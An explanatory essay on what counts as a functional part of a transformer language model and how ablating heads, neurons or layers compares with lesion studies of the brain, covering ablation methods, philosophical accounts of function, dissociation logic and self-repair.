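# What counts as a functional part of a transformer, and how ablating one compares with lesioning the brain

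## How a transformer and the cortex are built, and what it means to remove a piece

A transformer is a type of neural network, and nearly all of today's large language models are transformers. These models take in text and compute a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Engineers design the network's layout and training procedure. Training then sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. Nobody decides beforehand which weights will be used for grammar and which for arithmetic.

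Neurologists have long been similarly ignorant about the brain, and one of their oldest tools is the lesion study. They find patients with damage in a known place, establish what those patients can no longer do, and infer what the lost tissue used to contribute. Researchers can try the same with a language model, but they must first decide what its parts are, and they can alter a single number in the model as easily as a twelfth of its layers. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research into the internal mechanisms of networks, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide the work into three steps: breaking the network into pieces, proposing what each piece does, and testing the proposal. They consider it an open problem how to do the first step well.

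A component is a unit that the architecture defines, whatever it turns out to do. A functional part is a piece of a system that makes a distinct contribution to what the system does. We can identify a transformer's components from its design, but we need experiments to show that a given component is also a functional part.

### The transformer, step by step

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation, with one stack of layers to process the source sentence and another to produce the translation. Most language models since then keep only the second stack, the decoder. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains how these decoder-only models work.

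Text enters the model as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still study, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave this model the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Its thirteen words and one comma make fourteen tokens, each with its own position. For each position, the model looks up a vector that represents the token (768 numbers in GPT-2 small) and adds a vector that represents the position.

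From here on, each token position has one running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. It does no processing of its own. A transformer layer changes it in two updates:

x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The result, x″, becomes the x of the next transformer layer, and the two updates repeat through the last layer. The equations omit layer normalisation, which rescales the vector. Vaswani and colleagues applied it after each addition, but modern models apply it to the input of each block.

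The attention block is the only place where information passes between token positions. It consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. At position i, a head computes a weighted sum over that position and all earlier ones:

output(i) = Σ a(i,j) · x(j) · W_V · W_O, summed over all j ≤ i

The attention weights a(i,j) add up to one. The head computes them by comparing a "query" vector from position i with a "key" vector from each position j, so they change with the text. The matrices W_V and W_O, which stay the same for every text, determine what the head copies from position j and in what form it arrives at position i. The sum excludes later positions because a model predicting the next token must not have access to that token. Vaswani and colleagues described the block's output as the heads' results joined end to end and multiplied by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point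 out that this equals multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding up the products, so an experimenter can remove one head by dropping its term from the sum.

The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron; some papers write "feed-forward network") works on each token position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, passes every resulting number through a simple non-linear function g, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. Each of the numbers in the middle belongs to one hidden unit, or neuron. Ferrando and colleagues write the block as a sum over neurons:

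MLP(x′) = Σ n(u) · w_out(u), where n(u) = g(x′ · w_in(u))

Neuron u thus has an input vector, which determines how strongly it responds to x′, and an output vector, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to that response. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the units that researchers intervene on, uses "neuron" more broadly, for any single coordinate of any activation vector. Two papers can therefore count different numbers of neurons in the same model.

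After the last transformer layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For the sentence about the store, the token "Mary" should get a higher probability than "John".

### Addition, shared weights and a single route

Components add their outputs to a shared vector. If one writes x(0) for the vector at the start, the vector at the end is

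x(0) + the outputs of all attention heads + the outputs of all MLP blocks

and the scores follow from that sum by a single matrix multiplication, apart from a last normalisation. In GPT-2 small the sum has 157 terms: the initial vector, 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. An experimenter who deletes a whole transformer layer removes 13 of them, and x″ then simply equals x: the vector reaches the next transformer layer as it left the previous one. In a network without the running sum, each layer would have nothing to work on but the output of the layer before, and a deletion would break the chain. The terms are not independent of one another, however. Every head and MLP block computes its output from the sum so far, so a deletion in transformer layer 3 also alters what the later components contribute.

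A transformer applies the same weights at every token position. Vaswani and colleagues stress that their MLP block applies the same transformation at each position, with different weights in each layer, and an attention head likewise uses one set of matrices throughout the text. Only the input vector differs between positions. This sharing is a design choice, and *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) includes a GPT-2 variant in which every position has its own MLP weights. In the ordinary design, deleting a head's weights removes the head at every position. An experimenter can also overwrite a head's output at one position only, and Wang and colleagues accordingly treat each pairing of a head with a token position as a separate node.

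In a standard dense model, every input passes through every transformer layer in the same order, whether it is a poem, a sum or a line of computer code. Only the computed values differ between inputs. A head may attend to different positions, and a neuron that responds strongly to one text may stay near zero on the next. Many recent large models instead use a mixture of experts, in which a transformer layer holds several alternative MLPs and sends each token through a few of them. Each token still passes through every transformer layer.

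Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, notes that all the transformer layers in the stack have the same design and differ only in their learned weights. The architecture does not assign any layer its own task.

### How many parts a model has

GPT-2 small has 12 transformer layers, each with 12 attention heads and 3,072 MLP neurons, according to *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025). It therefore has 12 parts if we count layers, 144 if we count attention heads, or 36,864 if we count MLP neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the dimensions of six larger models and counts their neurons the same way, multiplying the number of transformer layers by the width of the MLP block. Two of the six appear here alongside GPT-2 small, with totals calculated from the published dimensions.

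| Unit | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1-70B | Mistral-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer layers | 12 | 80 | 88 |
| MLP blocks | 12 | 80 | 88 |
| Attention heads | 144 | 5,120 | 8,448 |
| Neurons | 36,864 | 2,293,760 | 2,523,136 |

The units also differ greatly in size. Leaving aside small bias terms, a neuron in GPT-2 small has 1,536 weights, 768 incoming and 768 outgoing. An attention head has 196,608, and a transformer layer has about 7.1 million, two thirds of them in the MLP block. Removing "one part" of this model can therefore mean removing any of these amounts. Transformer layers also vary in size between models. Mistral-Large has about 123 billion weights, roughly a thousand times as many as GPT-2 small's 124 million, but only about seven times as many transformer layers. Each of its layers has over a billion weights, more than ten times as many as the whole of GPT-2 small. Some weights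 are outside the transformer layers. In GPT-2 small, the table of token vectors has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers, which is close to a third of the model's weights.

A part may also be a set of neurons. As Mueller and colleagues note, n neurons give 2ⁿ candidate sets, so with 36,864 neurons nobody can try them all. Other researchers look for parts that the architecture does not mark out. A learned feature is a direction in activation space, meaning a particular weighted combination of many coordinates. Tools such as sparse autoencoders are trained to find these features, each of which is active on a recognisable kind of input. A weight component is a piece of the weight matrices that a decomposition method finds and that is meant to carry out one small part of the computation. There are infinitely many possible directions, so the number of parts found this way depends on the tool and its settings.

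### The cortex

The cerebral cortex is the outer sheet of the brain's two hemispheres. It is a few millimetres thick and so deeply folded that most of its surface lies hidden in the grooves. Anatomists divide the sheet into brain regions, which are patches spanning its full thickness that differ in tissue structure, connections or function. Examples are the primary visual cortex, at the back of the head, and Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, which neurologists have long associated with speech.

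The sheet consists of cortical layers stacked through its depth and parallel to its surface. The layers differ in the kinds of cells they contain, how densely the cells are packed, and where the cells' connections lead. Anatomists usually count six, from layer I at the outside to layer VI next to the white matter, though not all six are equally distinct in every region. Each layer is thin and extends sideways through many brain regions. A cortical layer has little more than the name in common with a transformer layer, which is a stage in a sequence of computations.

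A cortical column is a narrow group of biological neurons, typically a fraction of a millimetre across, that runs through all the cortical layers at right angles to them. Neuroscientists dispute whether it is a functional unit.

### Lesion and ablation

A lesion is damage to brain tissue. Strokes, tumours, head injuries and surgery can cause lesions, and experimenters make them deliberately in animals. A stroke kills the tissue that the blocked artery supplied, regardless of anatomical boundaries. Lesions of the cortex commonly go through its full thickness, so the patient loses every layer in all or part of a brain region.

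Ablation is the removal of a part's contribution to a network's computation. The experimenter runs the model on a text, overwrites the output of the chosen part with some other value, and lets the rest of the computation proceed from there. The weights can stay as they are, in which case the next run starts from an intact model. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the importance of a part A to a model M as a difference:

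Δ(M, A) = P(M without A) − P(M)

P is a measure of performance on a chosen task, and A may be anything from a neuron to a transformer layer. When P measures error, a large Δ means that the model does much worse without the part. The formula leaves open what "without A" means in practice. The next component needs some vector to work on, and the one it gets can affect the result. Three replacements are usual:

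- Zero ablation sets the part's output to zero. For a component that adds to the residual stream, this amounts to leaving its term out of the sum.
- Mean ablation substitutes the part's average output over some collection of texts. What varied from text to text disappears, and what all the texts had in common remains.
- Resample ablation substitutes the output that the part produced on another text.

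Suppose that a head adds a vector favouring the name "Mary" at the end of the sentence about the store. Under zero ablation, the head adds nothing. Under mean ablation, it adds its average output over other sentences. Wang and colleagues average over sentences with the same pattern but three unrelated names, so the vector still marks the next token as a name without indicating which one. Under resample ablation, the head adds the vector it produced for another sentence, such as one about Alice and Tom.

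"Mean" and "resample" ablation each cover more than one procedure. The mean can be taken over general text, examples of the task or, as in Wang and colleagues' work, altered examples that lack the information in question. For resample ablation, Li and Janson draw the other text at random, so the replacement carries no information about the original text. They call any method with this property a total ablation, which includes zero and mean ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses "resample" for a replacement taken from the same sentence with the decisive words changed. That replacement still depends on the original sentence, so Li and Janson class this method as a partial ablation and call it counterfactual ablation.

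## What would make a piece of a network a functional part

An ablation shows how much worse a model does without some piece, but it does not show that the piece was a sensible unit to remove. An experimenter who zeroed every third neuron in GPT-2 small would very likely measure a drop in performance, but the drop would not show that those neurons form a functional part.

People who discuss "the part that does X" often confuse three things. Suppose a model reads "The keys to the cabinet" and should now prefer "are" to "is". A researcher may be interested in a particular attention head, a component that exists regardless of what it does. Or she may be looking for the piece of the network that makes the verb agree with its subject, which is a functional part if there is such a piece. She may also want to know where the model represents that the subject is plural.

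These need not coincide. One head can do several jobs, and Mueller and colleagues report that this is almost always so. Many heads and neurons may share the job of agreement. The information may also be present in places where nothing uses it. Researchers commonly look for information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property such as "plural" from the model's activations. Mueller and colleagues warn that probes return many false positives, because an activation can correlate with a concept without affecting the model's answer.

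### Function as contribution to a capacity

In the 1970s the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed an account of function that does not depend on a designer's intentions, which makes it convenient for networks. He starts from a capacity of a whole system, such as the circulatory system's capacity to carry food, oxygen and waste around the body. We explain that capacity by analysing it into simpler capacities of the parts and describing how the parts are organised. The heart's function is to pump because the explanation appeals to its pumping. The heart also makes a noise, but the explanation has no use for the noise. In general terms:

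x has the function of doing F in a system S, relative to an analysis A of S's capacity to do G, if x can do F in S and A adequately explains S's capacity to do G partly by appealing to x's capacity to do F.

A function in this sense is always relative to a capacity. Cummins gives the example of an assembly line. A worker can do many things, but his function on the line is whichever of them helps explain how the product gets made. If the line makes two products, he may have a function in making one and none in making the other.

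Cummins adds that such an analysis is more illuminating when the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind. By that standard, "this head copies a name from earlier in the sentence" explains more than "this transformer layer helps to predict the next word", which explains little because it credits the part with the capacity we wanted to explain.

But the account takes the parts for granted. The workers on an assembly line are already distinct people, while a researcher studying a network has to decide whether to count heads, neurons or groups of them as the parts. Allen (2002) points out in *Real Traits, Real Functions?* that accounts of function based on engineering-style analysis let human interests determine where one trait ends and the next begins. Anyone who can build an explanation around an odd collection of neurons could then call that collection a part.

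The philosopher Carl Craver looked for a firmer criterion in the experiments of neuroscientists. When something touches the roundworm *C. elegans* on the head, the worm backs away. Some of its cells contribute to this movement and others do not. Craver called his criterion mutual manipulability. He held that a part belongs to the mechanism if three conditions are met:

- The part is inside the system.
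- Some change to the part's activity changes what the whole does.
- Some change to what the whole does changes the part's activity.

A neuroscientist tests the second condition by silencing or stimulating a neuron and watching the worm, and the third by tapping the worm's head and recording from the neuron. In a language model, an experimenter can test the second condition by ablating an attention head and checking whether the model still assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John" in the sentence about them. To test the third, the experimenter runs the model on sentences that do and do not call for a name and records the head's activity.

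The second condition excludes anything that accompanies a task without contributing to it. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) quotes an example from Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007). Blood flow in the brain changes when people perform a cognitive task, but preventing the increase would not stop them from performing the task, so Craver does not count it as a component of the mechanism. The condition also excludes information that a probe can read but the model never uses.

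Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, object that the criterion conflicts with the theory of causation that Craver based it on. Under that theory, we test whether A affects B by changing A in a way that could reach B only through A. But the worm's backing away consists of the activity of its neurons and muscles, so anything that changes the movement also changes some of those neurons or muscles directly. The experiment that the third condition requires is therefore impossible.

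Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, respond by treating the whole as a process with an input (the tap) and an output (the movement). In one experiment, the researcher supplies the input and records both the part and the output. In another, she supplies the input while inhibiting the part, and in a third she stimulates the part directly. She never intervenes on the whole itself. If the results fit together, the part's activity lies causally between input and output and belongs to the mechanism.

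They add a matching condition, which requires the activity an experimenter imposes to be of the same kind, and in the same range, as the activity the input produces. Overstimulating a worm's touch neuron can kill it, but brushing the worm with a hair does not. Matching matters at least as much in a language model, where an experimenter can set an activation to any number, including one that no real text would produce.

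A transformer suits this revised criterion well, because it has a definite input and output and each forward pass runs in one direction. But Baumgartner and Casini object that the criterion can only include parts, never exclude them. In an example they take from Craver and colleagues, either of a person's two kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood plasma alone, so removing one has no effect on that regulation, though both contribute to it. Similarly, later components in a network can make up for the loss of an ablated one, so an ablation without effect does not prove that the piece had no function.

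### Four tests

Cummins's and Craver's accounts suggest what to look for when dividing up a network, though neither offers a complete procedure. The table adds two considerations that matter for networks in particular: how strongly a piece is connected to its surroundings, and whether it is more than a product of how someone wrote the network down.

| Test | The piece passes if | The piece fails if |
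|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | changing it changes the model's behaviour | the behaviour stays the same whatever value the piece takes |
| Selectivity | it matters much more for some tasks than for others | all tasks suffer alike |
| Separability | its elements interact more strongly with one another than with the rest of the network | its outside connections are as strong as its inside ones |
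| Independence of notation | removing it has the same effect in every equivalent way of writing the network | the effect depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates |

To measure causal contribution, Mueller and colleagues use the indirect effect, a quantity from the statistical study of causes that amounts to Li and Janson's difference with the sign reversed:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

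Here x is the input, z is the piece, and m is some measure of the output, such as the probability of "Mary". In the first term z has its natural value z₁, and in the second the experimenter sets it to another value, z₂. If the probability of "Mary" is 0.7 in the normal run and 0.4 after the intervention, the indirect effect is 0.3. Having an indirect effect is a weak requirement for a functional part, because even an arbitrary collection, such as every third neuron, would probably meet it.

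Selectivity is a more demanding test than causal contribution. A model could not process any text without its table of token vectors, so the table makes an enormous causal contribution but is not selective. Whether a part looks selective also depends on which tasks the experimenter compares. A head that copies earlier words would appear to be specific to names if she tested it only on names and arithmetic, but not if she added other tasks that require copying. A part that fails this test may still have a function. On Cummins's account, a part that serves every capacity of a system has a function in each of them, though naming it after one task would be misleading.

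Separability comes from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon. He imagined a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room even out within hours, while differences between rooms last for days. If we list the cubicles room by room and write the rate of heat flow between every pair in a matrix, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and all the others are zero or small. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Each room behaves almost independently of the others over a short period and depends on them only in the aggregate over a long one, so one thermometer per room is enough for the long period.

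A transformer's architecture has few such walls, because every component reads the running sum of all earlier outputs. The trained weights determine how much a component responds to each of those outputs, so researchers have to measure which connections are strong. Simon's two timescales do not carry over either, because a forward pass has no period in which the parts settle. The matrix does carry over, so a set of neurons, or a whole transformer layer, is separable if most of its strong connections are between its own elements. The test does not apply to a single neuron, which has no inner elements.

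### Independence of notation

The weights of a trained network are one of many ways to write down the same computation. An attention head multiplies each token position's vector by W_V, which gives a value vector, and later by W_O. Only the product W_V · W_O affects the head's output. We can therefore put any invertible matrix M and its inverse between the two:

W_V · M · M⁻¹ · W_O = W_V · W_O

The head now has different value vectors and a different output matrix, but it behaves exactly as before on every text.

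Take a head with a value vector of only two numbers, v = (3, 1). Suppose that it attends to a single position and that its output map is the identity, so that it simply outputs (3, 1). Now rewrite it with the matrix A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]. (Here v is a column and A stands to its left; in the row notation above, M would be A transposed.) The new value vector is

u = Av = (3 + 1, 1) = (4, 1)

and the new output map is the inverse of A, which subtracts the second number from the first. The output is (4 − 1, 1) = (3, 1), as before. The two versions are the same head in different notation. An experimenter who removes pieces of it gets these results:

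| Intervention | Output, original version | Output, rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Zero the first coordinate of the value vector | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Zero the whole head | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The effect of zeroing the first coordinate depends on the notation, so the coordinate fails the test. The whole head passes.

Using another replacement value would not make the coordinate a functional part. Suppose that v averages (2, 2) over a collection of texts, so that u averages (4, 2). Mean ablation of the first coordinate changes the original output to (2, 1). In the rewritten version, the first coordinate is already at its mean of 4, so the output stays at (3, 1). Two experimenters using these two versions of the same head would therefore disagree about whether the first coordinate matters for this text.

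We cannot redraw the boundary between two heads in the same way, because each head computes its own attention weights and so combines values across positions in different proportions from its neighbours. If two heads always attended to the same positions in the same proportions, we could move content from one to the other without changing the model, and the boundary between them would be arbitrary too.

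MLP neurons differ from value coordinates because the non-linear function g acts on each neuron's number separately. Suppose g is the simplest common choice, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If two neurons receive the inputs (3, −1), they produce (3, 0). If we apply A first, the inputs become (2, −1), g turns them into (2, 0), and the inverse of A leaves them at (2, 0). The result has changed, so this is a different network, not the old one in another notation. We can still renumber the neurons without changing the network and, with this choice of g, double a neuron's input weights and halve its output weights. Neither alters the effect of zeroing the neuron, so the neuron passes the test.

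Mueller and colleagues' broad sense of "neuron" therefore covers two very different cases. The computation fixes the basis for the hidden units of an MLP block, but not for value coordinates, and mostly not for coordinates of the residual stream. We can rotate the residual stream vector and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to compensate, although normalisation restricts which rotations are possible.

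The test needs a limit on what counts as rewriting. We could replace any neuron with two copies of itself, each with half the output weights, without changing the model's behavior. Zeroing one copy would then remove only half of the original neuron's contribution. We could double a head in the same way, so heads and neurons pass the test only if rewriting keeps the number of units fixed. Removing a transformer layer has a definite effect, but we choose which blocks to group as a layer. Attention and MLP blocks alternate, and nothing in the computation pairs an attention block with the MLP block after it rather than the one before.

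A neuron can pass this test and still not be a functional part, because a network may spread each of its features over many neurons, an arrangement called superposition. Conversely, training might happen to line up something meaningful with a value coordinate, but the researcher would need evidence for this beyond the effect of zeroing that coordinate.

### Choosing a mediator

Mueller and colleagues consider the choice of unit from the experimenter's point of view. Their units are mediators, intermediate variables through which a cause has its effect. Here, a mediator is something inside the model that lies between the input text and the output, and almost any piece of a network can serve as one. Their survey compares the candidates mainly by how fine-grained and how numerous they are.

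The number of candidate parts matters because the direct method intervenes on each one in turn, which takes one run of the model per candidate. For a single text, that is 12 runs for the transformer layers of GPT-2 small but tens of thousands for its neurons. Testing the neurons of a large model takes millions of runs, each needing far more computation. Faster methods estimate all the effects at once from the model's gradients, but Mueller and colleagues caution that these estimates are not always accurate and are not strictly causal evidence.

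Transformer layers thus take the least compute to search, but they are also the most opaque units, because each encodes many features and plays many roles. Even if we know that a layer holds some information, we do not know how the layer encodes it or what later components do with it. Intervening on a whole layer also tends to affect more than the behaviour under study. Mueller and colleagues recommend layers as a starting point for closer investigation. They note that researchers have rarely removed a whole layer to see how behaviour changes, and that an early study that did so was done to make models smaller, not to interpret them.

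Attention heads are few enough to search one by one, and they carry information between token positions, so they are natural candidates for functional parts in tasks that depend on context. But a head outputs a whole vector, so it is hard to work out all its roles by looking at its activity. A neuron's activity is a single number, yet the same neuron may respond to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, in which case no single label fits it.

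To get around this, researchers look for learned features, whose directions need not coincide with any neuron. There are too many possible directions to check them all. The coefficients that define a direction are also not among the model's own weights, so researchers have to train a tool to find them, which can introduce errors. Even a single direction may be too simple. Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which needs at least two dimensions and puts Sunday next to both Saturday and Monday.

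They conclude that the right mediator depends on the goals of the study. They also call for new kinds of mediator with a better trade-off between being easy for humans to interpret and taking little computation to find, and for standard evaluations for comparing the kinds. Both qualities are good reasons for a researcher to work with a unit, but they aren't evidence that the network is organised in such units.

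### Marr's three levels

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) argues that part of the confusion comes from mixing different kinds of question. It proposes studying both brains and networks at three levels distinguished by the neuroscientist David Marr, and illustrates them with a cash register. At the computational level, we describe what the register does. It adds, so given 89 and 12, it returns 101. At the algorithmic level, we describe how it represents the numbers and what steps it follows. It might use decimal digits, add the last ones first and carry when the sum reaches ten, or it might work in binary. At the implementation level, we describe the gears or circuits that carry out the steps.

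Claims about grammar in a language model divide in the same way. "The model completes sentences grammatically" is a computational claim. "It finds the subject, determines its number and then chooses the verb" is algorithmic. "These neurons encode the number of the subject" is about implementation. Components belong to the implementation level and represented information to the algorithmic level. To show that a component is a functional part, we have to connect the two levels by showing that it carries out a particular step of the algorithm.

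He and colleagues argue that no level is sufficient alone. Neuroscientists have mapped all the neurons of *C. elegans* and their connections, but the map alone did not explain how the worm behaves. Still, knowledge at one level narrows the possibilities at another, because an algorithm must produce the observed behaviour and the hardware must be able to run it. In 2024, He and colleagues judged that most interpretability research had concentrated on implementation and that the computational level was relatively unexplored.

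The scheme helps us state a claim precisely, but it does not specify which units to use at the level of implementation. It also gives us a reason to be careful about inferring parts from behaviour. We cannot tell from a sum of 101 whether the register that returned it has a mechanism for carrying tens. Similarly, the description "finds the subject, then determines its number" may fit a model's answers perfectly even if no separate pieces of the network perform those two steps.

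### Whether there must be one correct division

Pluralists hold that a network can have several correct divisions, each suited to a different question. Cummins's definition fits this view, since it ties every function to a capacity that someone wants to explain. Craver and colleagues likewise define mechanisms by what they do, so there is a mechanism for the worm's backing away but no mechanism of the worm as such. On this view, the parts of a transformer that copy names may overlap with those that add numbers, and neither set has to be the true one. Simon's building can also be divided in more than one way, into cubicles for predicting the next hour or into rooms for predicting the next few days.

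Pluralism may make claims about parts too easy, because if a researcher's interests settle the boundaries, it is hard to see how she could be wrong about them. Baumgartner and Casini raise a related objection to Craver and colleagues. Craver originally wanted to tell good explanations from bad ones by whether they named all and only the relevant components, and a criterion that excludes nothing cannot do that. In practice, someone who edits a model also wants to know how the change will affect untested tasks, and a division that suits one task may not help predict the effects on others.

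Allen notes that accounts of function based on natural selection, unlike engineering-style ones, are usually thought to require objective boundaries between traits. Training provides no obvious boundaries of this kind in a network, because it adjusts all the weights together, each according to its effect on the model's error, and does not keep or discard heads, neurons or sets of neurons as units.

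A moderate pluralism is defensible despite these objections. The researcher's interests determine which capacity she explains, but not which pieces contribute to it, and the first coordinate of a value vector fails the test of notation whatever her interests are. If two divisions pass the tests for the same capacity, she can compare how well each predicts the results of new interventions. One set of pieces might prove selective and separable across a great many tasks, which would be a good reason to prefer it in general, but this has to be tested because the architecture does not guarantee it.

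Both sides tend to assume that a network can be divided well in at least one way. Simon was less certain about complex systems in general. He thought we might largely fail to understand a system without nearly separable parts, because we would have to follow all the interactions of its smallest elements at once. He also left open whether we understand the world because it comes in such parts, or whether it only seems to because we don't notice whatever doesn't.

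## What removing a part can and cannot show

Neurologists who study lesions and researchers who ablate parts of a language model often reason in the same way:

1. With X in place, the system can do task T.
2. Without X, it cannot.
3. Therefore X does T.

The two observations show that the system needed X for T under the conditions of the test. To conclude that X does T, we have to assume more:

- The failure reveals what X itself did.
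- T tests a single ability.
- The other parts go on working as before.
- The system without X is in a state that can teach us about the intact one.
- The parts contribute independently, so removing them one at a time is enough.

Researchers who damage language models to imitate aphasia also need these assumptions. So does anyone who argues that X plays no role in T because T survives without X.

### From a failure to a function

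In 1961, the psychologist Richard Gregory illustrated the problem with a radio. Removing a resistor may make the radio howl. The resistor limits a current, and the rest of the circuit howls when that current is wrong, but that doesn't make the resistor a howl suppressor. Removing a different resistor may produce the same howl. We can only say what either resistor contributes if we know how the radio works.

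Suppose that removing an attention head makes a language model start repeating one word. In Cummins's terms, the experiment shows that the head contributes to the model's capacity to write varied text. It does not identify the simpler capacity through which the head contributes, so it does not justify calling the head a repetition suppressor. The head might mark words the text has already used, or do something less obvious.

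Studying damage can also identify the right component. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a fictional neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows in various places. She picks out the few whose only problem is the display and finds that their damage overlaps on the video card. She correctly concludes that a computer needs its video card to show a picture, but she still doesn't know how the card produces one.

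### Lesions of a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the inference on a machine that engineers understand completely, a simulated MOS 6502. This processor was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. It has 3,510 transistors of the kind they studied. They removed these one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

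Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. No transistor in the processor is specialised for a game, though the usual reasoning would count some of the 385 as Donkey Kong transistors and others as Space Invaders transistors. The transistors implement simple operations such as adding two binary digits, and a game fails if it happens to depend on an operation that the missing transistor supported.

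The mistake here lies mainly in the tasks. A game like Donkey Kong combines many operations, so when it fails to start, there is little evidence of which one broke. Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single mathematical operation. They add that neuroscientists have the same difficulty, because it is extremely hard to devise a behaviour that requires only one aspect of the brain. Predicting the next word also combines several operations. To complete even the sentence about Mary and John, a model has to detect that a name should come next, find the names in the text, and identify which one has already appeared twice.

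### Dissociations

Neuropsychologists try to isolate abilities by comparing tasks. If damage impairs task 1 and spares task 2, they call the result a dissociation. A single dissociation is weak evidence for separate parts, because task 1 may be harder, and any damage would then affect it first. The evidence is stronger when a second patient shows the opposite pattern, which is called a double dissociation. The patient known as H.M. could repeat a short list of digits but could not form lasting new memories of events. Another patient, K.F., could hold only one or two digits in mind, yet his long-term memory was normal. Difficulty alone cannot explain both cases, since each task would have to be harder than the other.

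A double dissociation does not by itself show that the brain has one part for each task. In the microprocessor, a transistor whose loss stops only Donkey Kong and another whose loss stops only Space Invaders give a perfect double dissociation between the games, but they don't show that the chip has a separate part for each game.

David Plaut and Tim Shallice found a subtler example in the early 1990s, in a small artificial network they trained to read. One pathway converted a word's letters into features representing its meaning, and a second, the clean-up pathway, pulled a rough pattern of features towards the nearest meaning the network had learned. Concrete words, such as "bed", had more features than abstract ones. When Plaut and Shallice damaged the pathway from letters to meaning, the network read concrete words better than abstract ones, because richer meanings gained more from the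 clean-up. It read abstract words better than concrete ones after severe damage to the clean-up pathway.

The network used both pathways for every word, although these crossed deficits alone might suggest that it had one module for concrete words and another for abstract words. The double dissociation reflected a real difference in what the two pathways do, but that difference did not match the division between the tasks. We can safely conclude from a double dissociation that two tasks do not depend on the same resources to exactly the same degree. To name the parts after the tasks, we need independent evidence of what the parts do.

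### Effects on the parts that remain

In 1994 the neuropsychologist Martha Farah criticised what she called the locality assumption, which is that damage to one part of the brain leaves the other parts working normally. If it holds, the patient's behaviour is that of a normal brain without the damaged part. Farah argued that it often fails because the parts of the brain interact so heavily.

One of Farah's examples was face blindness. Some patients cannot recognise familiar faces but learn to pair a face with its correct name faster than with a wrong one. Researchers had explained this by supposing that recognition was intact but disconnected from awareness. She and her colleagues trained a small network to associate faces with names, then damaged the units that processed faces. The network failed to name the faces, but it too learned correct pairings faster than incorrect ones. It had kept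 enough knowledge to help relearning, even though it had no separate system for awareness.

A brain lesion can also cause a loss of function in distant, undamaged regions connected to it. The neurologist Constantin von Monakow named this effect diaschisis in the early twentieth century. After a stroke in one cerebral hemisphere, for example, activity may drop in the opposite half of the cerebellum. A patient's symptom may therefore come from a region that looks healthy on a scan.

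Locality cannot hold strictly in a transformer either, because every component takes as input the sum of all earlier outputs. But an experimenter can measure how the other components respond, using two quantities that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) took from the statistical study of causes in *The Hydra Effect*. The direct effect of ablating a component is the change in the output when every other component keeps its original value. The total effect is the change when the later components respond to the ablation. Mueller and colleagues call the total effect, with its sign reversed, the indirect effect.

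If we ignore the last normalisation, each component adds its own share to the score, or logit, of "Mary", so removing a head whose share is 0.5 has a direct effect of −0.5. The total effect is often smaller than the direct effect, even though later components also lose an input that they may have needed.

### Self-repair

Suppose that the logit of "Mary" falls by only 0.2 when we remove the head. Later components have made up for the other 0.3, which is the amount of self-repair:

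self-repair = total effect − direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

Wang and colleagues had already noticed something like this in GPT-2 small in 2022. When they removed the heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over some of the copying. They suspected that dropout caused this, because it switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network doesn't rely too much on any one of them.

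McGrath and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion weights and 32 transformer layers from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated each attention block and each MLP block in turn by replacing its output with its output on other statements. In their examples, ablating one attention block made a later one contribute more, which they named the Hydra effect. They also found that some late MLP blocks normally lower the score of the leading token, and lower it less after an ablation. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair.

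Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single attention heads, using ordinary text instead of factual statements. They found it in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families, but it was far less regular than a figure like 70% suggests, varying widely from one token to the next even for the same head. Sometimes the later components overcompensated, and the model did better without the head than with it.

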